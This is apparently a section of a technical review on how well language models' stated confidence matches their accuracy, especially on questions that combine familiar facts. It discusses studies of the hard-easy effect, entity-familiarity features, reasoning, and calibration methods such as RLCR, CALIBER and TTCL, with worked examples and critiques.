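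Incoherent probabilities can't all be right, and there is always a coherent set that is closer to the truth, as Zhu and Griffiths note. In the first example, changing 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.625, 0.525, 0.375 and 0.775 satisfies the identity and reduces the total squared error by 0.0025, whether A, B, both or neither turns out to be true. The guaranteed improvement is small, and not every correction provides it. Dividing each pair of probabilities by its sum, as Zhu and colleagues did, can increase the error, while splitting the excess or shortfall equally between the two never does.

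Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that is 95% sure that Hamlet's country is Norway, and 95% sure that Norway's capital is Oslo, can coherently be about 90% sure that the capital of Hamlet's country is Oslo, when it is Copenhagen. Coherent probabilities can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass all their tests by giving every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3 on every item.

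Calibration and coherence can conflict. On Yavuz's combined questions, as explained earlier, a confidence of 0.6 in every answer would be roughly calibrated. But if a model were 95% sure of each fact, giving "Copenhagen" only 0.6 would be incoherent. To be both calibrated and coherent, the model would have to get better at combining the facts or become less sure of facts that it knows.

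## Why might confidence stay high when a combination is new?

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the hardest multi-hop questions than on single-fact trivia, but its confidence was only about 8 points lower. The difficulty of the questions may be enough to explain this, whether or not they were new. A familiar name in a question may also make a model more willing to answer, and its stated confidence may partly measure something other than its chance of being right. The studies behind these explanations were not designed to test new combinations, so applying their findings to new combinations is an inference.

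### Harder questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Language models showed the same effect on LifeEval, the test in which Michael and colleagues asked them to guess a person's age at death. The questions differ only in the person's sex, current age and the margin of error, so the difficulty changes while the task stays the same. At the narrowest margin, the models were overconfident by about 25 percentage points. At the widest, 20 years either way, they were underconfident by 11.5 points, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a real probability of 92.0%.

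A straight line through those two results gives a rough rule, with both quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{confidence} \approx 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a model follows this rule on every question, so that novelty has no effect of its own.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| New combinations | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
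| Familiar and equally hard | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The third row shows that new combinations don't make the model overconfident, although a study with only the first two rows would seem to show that they do. If the model's confidence on the new combinations were 0.65 instead, the extra 0.14 would need another explanation.

To choose equally hard questions, a researcher should select them using one set of attempts and measure accuracy and confidence on another. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each familiar question right. A researcher could ask each question once and keep a selection in which only 40% of the answers were right, but the model's expected accuracy on those questions would still be 60% if it tried them again.

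The strength of the hard-easy effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how many points each model's overconfidence rose for every point that the best achievable accuracy fell. The increase averaged 0.17 points for five reasoning models and 0.73 points for six chat models. For Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, it was 0.996 points.

On LifeEval, the value for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.94. If the model's accuracy fell in step with the best achievable accuracy, its confidence fell by only about 0.06 points for each point of accuracy. On the multi-hop questions, its confidence fell by about 0.15 points for each point of accuracy. Its confidence was therefore at least as insensitive to difficulty on LifeEval, where the form of the question never changes, as on questions that combine facts. The multi-hop result can be explained without a separate effect of novelty,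 although the comparison is rough because the two tasks are so different.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain why confidence stays high. If it did, confidence would still fall, just not enough. On Spider, however, confidence rose as the wording of the questions became more unusual. Difficulty also doesn't explain why confidence is so loosely tied to accuracy.

### Familiar names

Confidence could be tracking familiarity instead. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

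They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest. They then searched for features that were active at the last token of known names but rarely at that of unknown ones, or the reverse.

The researchers found features for known names and features for unknown names, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name. As a check, they tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature for unknown names was active more often on these titles, and the feature for known names less often.

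Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activity of these features in the instruction-tuned version of the 2-billion-parameter model. They used 100 questions about unknown names, some of which the model normally declined to answer.

- Increasing the feature for unknown names made the model decline almost every time.
- Preventing the model from using that feature made it decline much less often.
- Increasing the feature for known names made it decline slightly less often.

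For example, the model normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but increasing the known-name feature made it answer August 1, 1994. Increasing the unknown-name feature made it decline to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it could otherwise give. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes circuits that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that builds on both studies, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. A review of the paper notes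 that a name such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the fact in question.

A combined question could cause the same problem. "Hamlet" is a very familiar name, so its features would make the model more likely to answer, whether the question asks for the capital of Hamlet's country or that country's third-longest river. These models also process text from left to right, so if the question starts with the name, the features at that point can't reflect the rest of the question or whether the model can take the second step.

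This explanation has several gaps. Ferrando and colleagues mainly measured whether the model declined to answer, but a model can answer with low confidence. They also dropped the names in between, which removed many of the cases most likely to mislead a model, where it knows a name but few facts about it.

The researchers' closest examples of new combinations were a few altered titles, used as illustrations. The feature for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men", even though every word in them is common. This suggests that the feature responds to the whole name and can detect some unfamiliar combinations. But these titles don't refer to anything well known, whereas a two-step question can have a correct answer that the model can work out. Testing whether familiarity raises confidence would require two-step questions about famous and obscure names, with the model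 answering both kinds correctly equally often. If the explanation is right, the model should be more confident on the questions about famous names.

### When one condition dominates another

Knowledge overshadowing is another way a familiar part could mislead a model. It occurs when a question contains two conditions and the model answers as if only the more common one were there. Suppose a model's training data often gives a drug's dose as two tablets but rarely mentions that people with kidney disease should take one. If the model ignores a patient's kidney disease, it will recommend two tablets as confidently as for anyone else. That confidence may be well calibrated for patients in general but would be far too high for this one.

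Overshadowing could explain some of the errors described earlier. Networks trained on CFQ left out words such as "female", and Llama 3.1 8B may have overlooked the "neither" in "neither/nor" options. But these results didn't come from tests of overshadowing, and they could have other explanations. A proper test would vary how often each condition appears in training, then measure errors and confidence on the same combined questions.

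### How models produce a stated confidence

Verbalized confidence could also be misleading because of how models produce it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when it has to state it, or earlier. The study mainly used Gemma 3 27B, which rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions with phrases such as "Almost certain".

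The evidence suggests that the model forms its confidence immediately after the answer and retrieves it later. Shifting the activations at the first token after the answer towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the token where the model was about to state its confidence, the same kind of change worked best in layers 30–35, which fits a signal that moves there from the earlier token. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect.

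To check whether the activations after an answer only recorded what the answer was, the researchers took them from an answer the model had rated low and inserted them after a different answer it had rated high. The second answer's rating dropped, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activations between two answers with similar ratings had much less effect.

They also found that the activations after the answer helped predict the stated confidence after accounting for token probabilities. The rating therefore seems to include some evaluation of whether the answer fits the question. For combined questions, this evaluation could help detect that "Denmark" isn't a capital. But if it relies on the same associations that produced the error, it could fail to detect it. The researchers used standard trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they didn't test which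 happens.

### Confidence and commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision, averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and type of rating. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. For the four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did (AUROCs of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68).

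A gap like this can arise even if the ratings reflect only evidence about correctness. Suppose a model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to four answers and withholds any below 0.5. The confidences perfectly separate the answers it gives from those it withholds, so the AUROC for that distinction is 1. If only the answers at 0.9 and 0.4 are correct, the AUROC for correctness is 0.75.

For the four models that didn't reason first, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49).

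Kumaran interprets the remainder as the model's readiness to commit to its answer. But random error in the rating could produce the same result if it persists until the decision. If a model's internal assessment of an answer is too high, the model may both rate the answer higher and be more likely to give it, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. In either case, part of the rating affects what the model does but doesn't indicate how accurate it is.

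This could keep confidence high on new combinations if models commit to answers on them as readily as on familiar questions. Kumaran's results don't show whether they do, because the question sets weren't sorted by novelty. But models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every test, so their readiness to commit is related to accuracy.

### Little knowledge of their own weaknesses

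Two models can know the same facts but differ in which ones they can combine. A model would need some knowledge of its own weaknesses to lower its confidence on the right questions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found little evidence of such knowledge in 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six sets covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code.

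On the factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. On general-knowledge questions adapted from the SQuAD question set, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, a model that predicts it can answer a question should usually do better on it than one that predicts it can't. They measured this relation with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even this slight relation disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy.

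An easier set of mathematics problems was the exception. The average there was 0.072, and the relation still held between models of similar accuracy. The relation came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first, so their answers were based on an actual attempt.

The average confidence of all the models often predicted one model's accuracy better than that model's own confidence did. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence, measured by asking it 20 times, had an AUROC of 0.62 for predicting its right answers, while the average confidence had an AUROC of 0.75. For GPT-4o on the easier mathematics problems, the figures were 0.63 and 0.74.

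Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure, which weakens any correlation, so finer measures might reveal more self-knowledge. But the results fit a simple account in which models estimate difficulty from signs that any model could detect. Moran and Whiting suggest the question's length, vocabulary and apparent complexity as such signs.

A question such as "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" is short and uses common words, so it would look easy if judged by length and vocabulary. But the wording also shows that the question takes two steps to answer, and models could learn to treat that as a sign of difficulty.

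### What next-token training rewards

All these results concern stated confidence or the decision to answer. For sampling agreement, Nakkiran and colleagues propose a theory of why models should be calibrated after pretraining, even though calibration is not an explicit objective of pretraining.

The theory starts from the logarithmic loss described earlier, which pretraining is meant to reduce. Suppose that on a certain group of questions, a model gives a probability of 0.7 to its most common answer, counting all the ways to phrase it, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 6/7, reducing the total to 0.6, and multiply the probabilities of all other answers by 4/3. The average change in loss would be

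$$0.6 \ln\frac{7}{6} - 0.4 \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023.$$

The loss falls, so being overconfident made the model worse at the task it was trained for. More generally, let $c$ be the total probability of the most common answer to a question $x$. An adjustment of this kind changes the probability of each phrasing $z$ of that answer to

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)},$$

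where $\tau$ is any function that depends only on $c$ and takes values between −1 and 1. Other answers keep their original probabilities, apart from rescaling so that everything adds up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

The rest of the theory, which is less certain, assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether an adjustment is easy depends on whether the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. This prediction doesn't require determining whether an answer is right. The model needs it because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to adjust the beginning of every phrasing of that answer before it has written any of them.

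This leads to three predictions:

- Models with only pretraining should be calibrated when they answer immediately.
- Instruction tuning can destroy this calibration if it uses reinforcement learning or human preferences, because those methods don't minimize the same loss.
- Step-by-step reasoning can also destroy it, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

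Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. The results broadly matched the predictions. One comparison used three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that differed only in their training. The version with only pretraining and the one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences. In the conference version of the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues put the conclusion more strongly, stating that instruction tuning "systematically" breaks this calibration.

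When they used reasoning, models with only pretraining were underconfident on school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

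Difficulty alone doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. When models with only pretraining answered immediately, their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. They were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. The hard-easy effect on LifeEval may partly depend on asking instruction-tuned models to state their confidence.

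### What the theory implies for new combinations

Nakkiran and colleagues did not test new combinations, and their theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data. For example, they expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

Confidence can stay high on new combinations because training penalizes overconfidence only on text in the training data. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right half the time, the excess loss is about 0.51 nats per question. A type of question that never occurs in training adds nothing to the training loss, so training does not directly correct the model's confidence on it.

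A new combination won't necessarily cause overconfidence. Much pretraining text contains combinations the model hasn't seen before, and training penalizes the model each time it predicts one of them too confidently. The model could therefore learn a general rule, such as being less confident when a question requires a second step.

In a version of the theory that covers several types of question, a model can be calibrated on each type if it can recognize the type and predict its own answers to it. By extension, a model with only pretraining could remain calibrated on a new pairing of facts if its training data contained many similar pairings. There would be less reason to expect this for facts in entirely new roles. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the network could hardly use a fact as the second step of a chain if that fact had only appeared alone in training. Nothing in that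 training would have penalized the network for being confident on such chains.

Calibration also seems unlikely for the small networks trained on COGS. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because their developers keep training after the loss on test data has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before then. Csordás and colleagues trained their COGS networks past the point where the loss on held-out combinations began to rise, even though the loss on familiar sentences fell as usual.

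Researchers could test these inferences by teaching invented facts to a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, then sampling answers to two-step questions about those facts. They would need to check that both models know each fact, and include familiar questions of equal difficulty. If only the instruction-tuned model is overconfident on the new questions, instruction tuning would be a more likely cause than novelty. If both models are overconfident on the new questions but calibrated on the familiar ones, that would be strong evidence that novelty itself keeps confidence too high.

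## Do reasoning and calibration training help on new combinations?

Reasoning and calibration training can both improve calibration on ordinary questions, but a limited search found no study that tested either on combinations known to be absent from training. Most of the evidence concerns general shift, such as from mathematics to trivia, and a little concerns combinations presumed to be new.

### Does reasoning first improve calibration?

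Reasoning can help a model answer combined questions. Once it has written that Hamlet's country is Denmark, it only has to supply Denmark's capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick found smaller compositionality gaps in models that reason. But the model's confidence could still be wrong, and three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets of hard multiple-choice questions. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.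 The table shows two of the pairs on the factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | No | 71.8 | 0.129 | 51.7 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7 | 0.042 | 49.1 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | No | 81.4 | 0.084 | 64.0 | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4 | 0.029 | 57.0 | 0.209 |

Both reasoning models were better calibrated on NonambigQA despite being less accurate, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. The difference is that Qwen2.5 rarely expressed doubt. It chose one of the top two confidence ranges for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings more widely.

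To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. Removing the part where it discussed its confidence raised the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the detours, where it tried alternatives or went back on a step, raised the ECE to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). They conclude that the confidence becomes more accurate because the model explores alternatives. However, the second edit kept only the parts that supported the final answer, and removing any evidence against that answer could by itself have made the model more confident.

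A separate experiment supports their conclusion better. When they showed the non-reasoning models three examples of this kind of exploratory reasoning, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion with a different task in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether experts had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On average, the model guessed higher confidence than the experts had given, and this excess grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens.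 A second test, on how firmly experts classify substances as causes of cancer, showed a similar increase.

These results don't measure calibration in the sense used here, because the model never stated how likely its own guess was to be right. If it guesses "high" for a statement that experts labelled "medium", it has overestimated their confidence, but it may have been very unsure of the guess. The changes in accuracy are also smaller than they look. The initial rise amounts to 10 statements and the later fall to 28, and comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference.

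Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning more directly in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* by varying the amount of reasoning and asking models how confident they were in their own answers. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. Little changed on StrategyQA, whose questions come closest to this report's subject because they require unstated intermediate steps.

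Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. More reasoning raised o3-mini's average confidence in its wrong answers by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2.

### How the three results fit together

Longer reasoning can improve calibration on one set of questions and harm it on another even if it raises confidence on both. The figures in this table are invented:

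| Questions | Effort | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science problems | Low | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Science problems | High | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Obscure facts | Low | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Obscure facts | High | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

When models reason for longer on the science problems, their accuracy rises more than their confidence, so they become less overconfident. On questions about obscure facts, confidence rises more than accuracy, because a model can't work out an obscure fact by thinking for longer.

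This doesn't explain why Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on trivia, where accuracy hardly changed. The likely reason is that they compared reasoning models with very overconfident models that don't reason at length, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already do. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue for longer, calibration didn't reliably improve. Some reasoning therefore seems better than none, but more reasoning seems to help mainly when it leads to more right answers.

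The effect of reasoning on a new combination may depend on whether the model can find the step that joins the parts. If it can, reasoning should raise both accuracy and confidence. Otherwise, a long argument built from familiar facts could make the model more confident in a wrong answer. None of the three studies tests this. Their question sets differ in subject and difficulty, and nobody checked which combinations were in the training data, so the results are at most evidence about general distribution shift.

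Having a model review its reasoning gave mixed results. Mei and colleagues showed a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, asked the copy to look for flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 0.90–0.95 nearly doubled.

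### Early attempts to transfer learned confidence

A model can also learn to estimate its confidence from examples of its own right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) estimate on trivia. On new tasks, it still ranked questions usefully but was poorly calibrated. A few labelled answers from the new task might be enough to recalibrate it.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested whether calibration transfers between kinds of arithmetic, using a set of tasks called CalibratedMath. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each of many groups of addition and subtraction problems, then trained it to state its accuracy on the whole group as its confidence in each answer. If it got 61% of a group right, the training label for every answer in that group, right or wrong, was 61%.

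They tested the trained model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table also includes the probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer before this training, and results from a version trained to give a probability that its answer is true, much like P(True). The last row shows the result of using the same confidence for every answer, chosen to fit the training problems. The calibration error is like ECE, with equal numbers of answers in each group.

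| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by trained model | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

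Stated confidence transferred best to the questions with several right answers. GPT-3's median accuracy across tasks was 65% on these questions, compared with 21% on the training problems, so its confidence had to rise for it to stay calibrated, and it did rise, but not enough.

On multiplication and division, the trained model's stated confidence was no better than a constant by the Brier score and had more than twice the calibration error. The paper's conclusion that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well to both tests therefore overstates the result on this test. The trained model has better scores in another of the paper's comparisons (0.127 and 0.106), but the constant still has the lower calibration error.

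Going from addition to multiplication is a general distribution shift rather than a new combination of familiar operations, because multiplication is itself a different operation. GPT-3 had also probably seen plenty of both in pretraining.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. Standard training for reasoning models rewards only right answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model has good reason to believe. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for confidence that doesn't match the outcome, and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. Its answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the reward is that score minus the squared difference between $q$ and the score. This is equivalent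 to the reward that Guo and colleagues used on multi-hop questions, so the model again gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

When $q = p$, this equals $p^2$, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. This second property would not hold if the penalty were the logarithmic loss. A calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would then receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which would receive 0.

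Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and another on mathematics, then tested each on the kind of question it was trained on and on other kinds. The table gives the ECE.

| Training | HotpotQA-trained: HotpotQA | HotpotQA-trained: six other sets | Mathematics-trained: mathematics | Mathematics-trained: five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
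| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks by about half, whereas standard training made it slightly worse. The loss in accuracy was under one percentage point on HotpotQA and on mathematics. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Adding the analysis to the model with standard training reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

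The 0.03 on HotpotQA is the best result here on questions that combine facts. The pairs of facts in the test questions may well have been new to the model, so they count as presumed-new combinations. But the result is weak evidence about failures to combine facts, because Damani and colleagues supplied paragraphs with each question and left out one or both of the relevant ones in two-thirds of cases. A model could do well by lowering its confidence whenever a relevant paragraph was missing, even if it couldn't tell whether it had combined the facts correctly. The tested model had also trained on 20,000 questions of the same kind.

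### Asking for confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR trains a single confidence, stated at the end. *CALIBER* adds one at the beginning, so the model works in three steps:

1. It reads the question and states how likely it is to solve it.
2. It reasons and gives an answer.
3. It states how likely that answer is to be right.

During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six that succeeded and 0 for the other two. Yang and colleagues call calibration to the first target "capability calibration" and calibration to the second "response calibration."

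The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on science and factual questions. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of other methods under the same conditions. The table gives the ECE.

| Test | 7B, right answers only | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, right answers only | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
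| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE of all the methods in every case except SimpleQA with the larger model, where a method that trains a single confidence towards a mixture of the two targets reached 0.374. Swapping the targets raised the ECE in all six of these tests, so matching each confidence to its own target also seems to matter outside mathematics.

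Lower ECE didn't always mean more informative confidence. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.584 before any calibration training and 0.585 after CALIBER, so its ECE improved because its confidence was lower overall. Its Brier score was 0.246, but it got 38% of the questions right and would have scored a better 0.236 by stating 0.38 every time. The TriviaQA result is more impressive, with a Brier score of 0.173 compared with 0.233 for the best constant confidence. Both models got only 5% of SimpleQA right, so a model that always stated a confidence of 0 would have had an ECE of 0.05.

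Reasoning moved the smaller model's confidence in the right direction, but only slightly. On the three new tests, its second confidence was on average 5.0 percentage points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong.

Comparing the two confidence scores could help researchers study new combinations. If the words in a question look familiar, the first score might be high, and the second would show whether the model's confidence fell after it tried to combine the parts. So far, all of CALIBER's results outside mathematics come from tests of general shift.

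### Adjusting to the test questions without answers

RLCR doesn't always transfer as well as it did for Damani and colleagues. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and found that it was still poorly calibrated on factual questions. This led them to develop test-time calibration learning (TTCL), which continues the training on the test questions without using the correct answers:

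1. The model answers each question 32 times, with a confidence each time.
2. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards responses that give it.
3. It rewards each stated confidence for being close to the share of the 32 responses that gave the same answer.
4. It applies the first reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and the second only to the confidence.

The method takes its targets from the model's earlier answers and updates them slowly. If the targets came from the latest answers, the model could drift towards giving the same wrong answer every time with full confidence.

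| Questions | ECE before training | ECE after RLCR on mathematics | ECE after TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.338 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Natural Questions | 0.873 | 0.730 | 0.290 |
| HotpotQA | 0.822 | 0.633 | 0.292 |
| TriviaQA | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.426 |
| SimpleQA | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.270 |

The errors after RLCR are much larger than the average of 0.25 that Damani and colleagues report for their mathematics-trained model. One reason may be that these questions were harder for the model. Its accuracy after RLCR was only 13% on Natural Questions, while the mathematics-trained model averaged 51% on its five unfamiliar sets, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by a wider margin.

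Transfer also depends on the direction. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions, its ECE on AMC fell from 0.383 to 0.103, slightly better than the 0.131 it reached after training on mathematics.

TTCL greatly reduced the error on all four factual sets, but the tests used the same questions the model had just adapted to, so they don't show how well TTCL would work on other questions, even of the same kind. Most of this evidence concerns general distribution shift rather than new combinations specifically. HotpotQA may include combinations presumed to be new, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the model knew each fact separately.

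The method also has a weakness on new combinations, because it assumes that answers the model gives more often are more likely to be right. Suppose the model is asked 32 times for the capital of Hamlet's country, and answers "Denmark" 28 times and "Copenhagen" four times. TTCL would reward "Denmark" and train the model to state a confidence of 0.875 in it.

The paper includes a theorem that limits how far the method's training objective can be from the ideal one. The difference is at most twice the average gap between an answer's share and its true chance of being right. In this example, "Denmark" has a share of 0.875 and is wrong, and "Copenhagen" has a share of 0.125 and is right, so the gap is 0.875 for both answers and the limit is 1.75. Both objectives are averages of squared errors between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing further here.

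### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling changes a model's probabilities without retraining it. If the model gives possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. One chooses $T$ using questions with known answers, then keeps it fixed. The method assumes that answers with a given confidence will be right as often in use as on those questions.

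Suppose there are two possible answers, and on familiar questions the model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. A temperature of 2 lowers that confidence to 0.75, which matches its accuracy. If the model is right only 35% of the time on new combinations when its original confidence is 0.9, the adjusted confidence is still 0.75, which is too high by 0.40. Choosing a new temperature for the new combinations wouldn't fix this, because with two answers no temperature can lower the probability of the more likely one below 0.5.

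An ensemble averages the confidences of several models, which usually differ in their random starting point. If three models give a wrong answer confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their squared errors average 0.42, while the squared error of the average confidence, 0.6, is 0.36. The reduction of 0.06 equals the variance of the three confidences. If all three models had given 0.9, averaging would not have reduced the error.

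Ensembles therefore depend on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. It is doubtful that they do so on new combinations, since models trained on the same data lack the same combinations and may all fall back on the same familiar pattern. The ReaCT benchmark can't show whether they do, because Zheng and Lapata used disagreement between ten models to choose its sentences.

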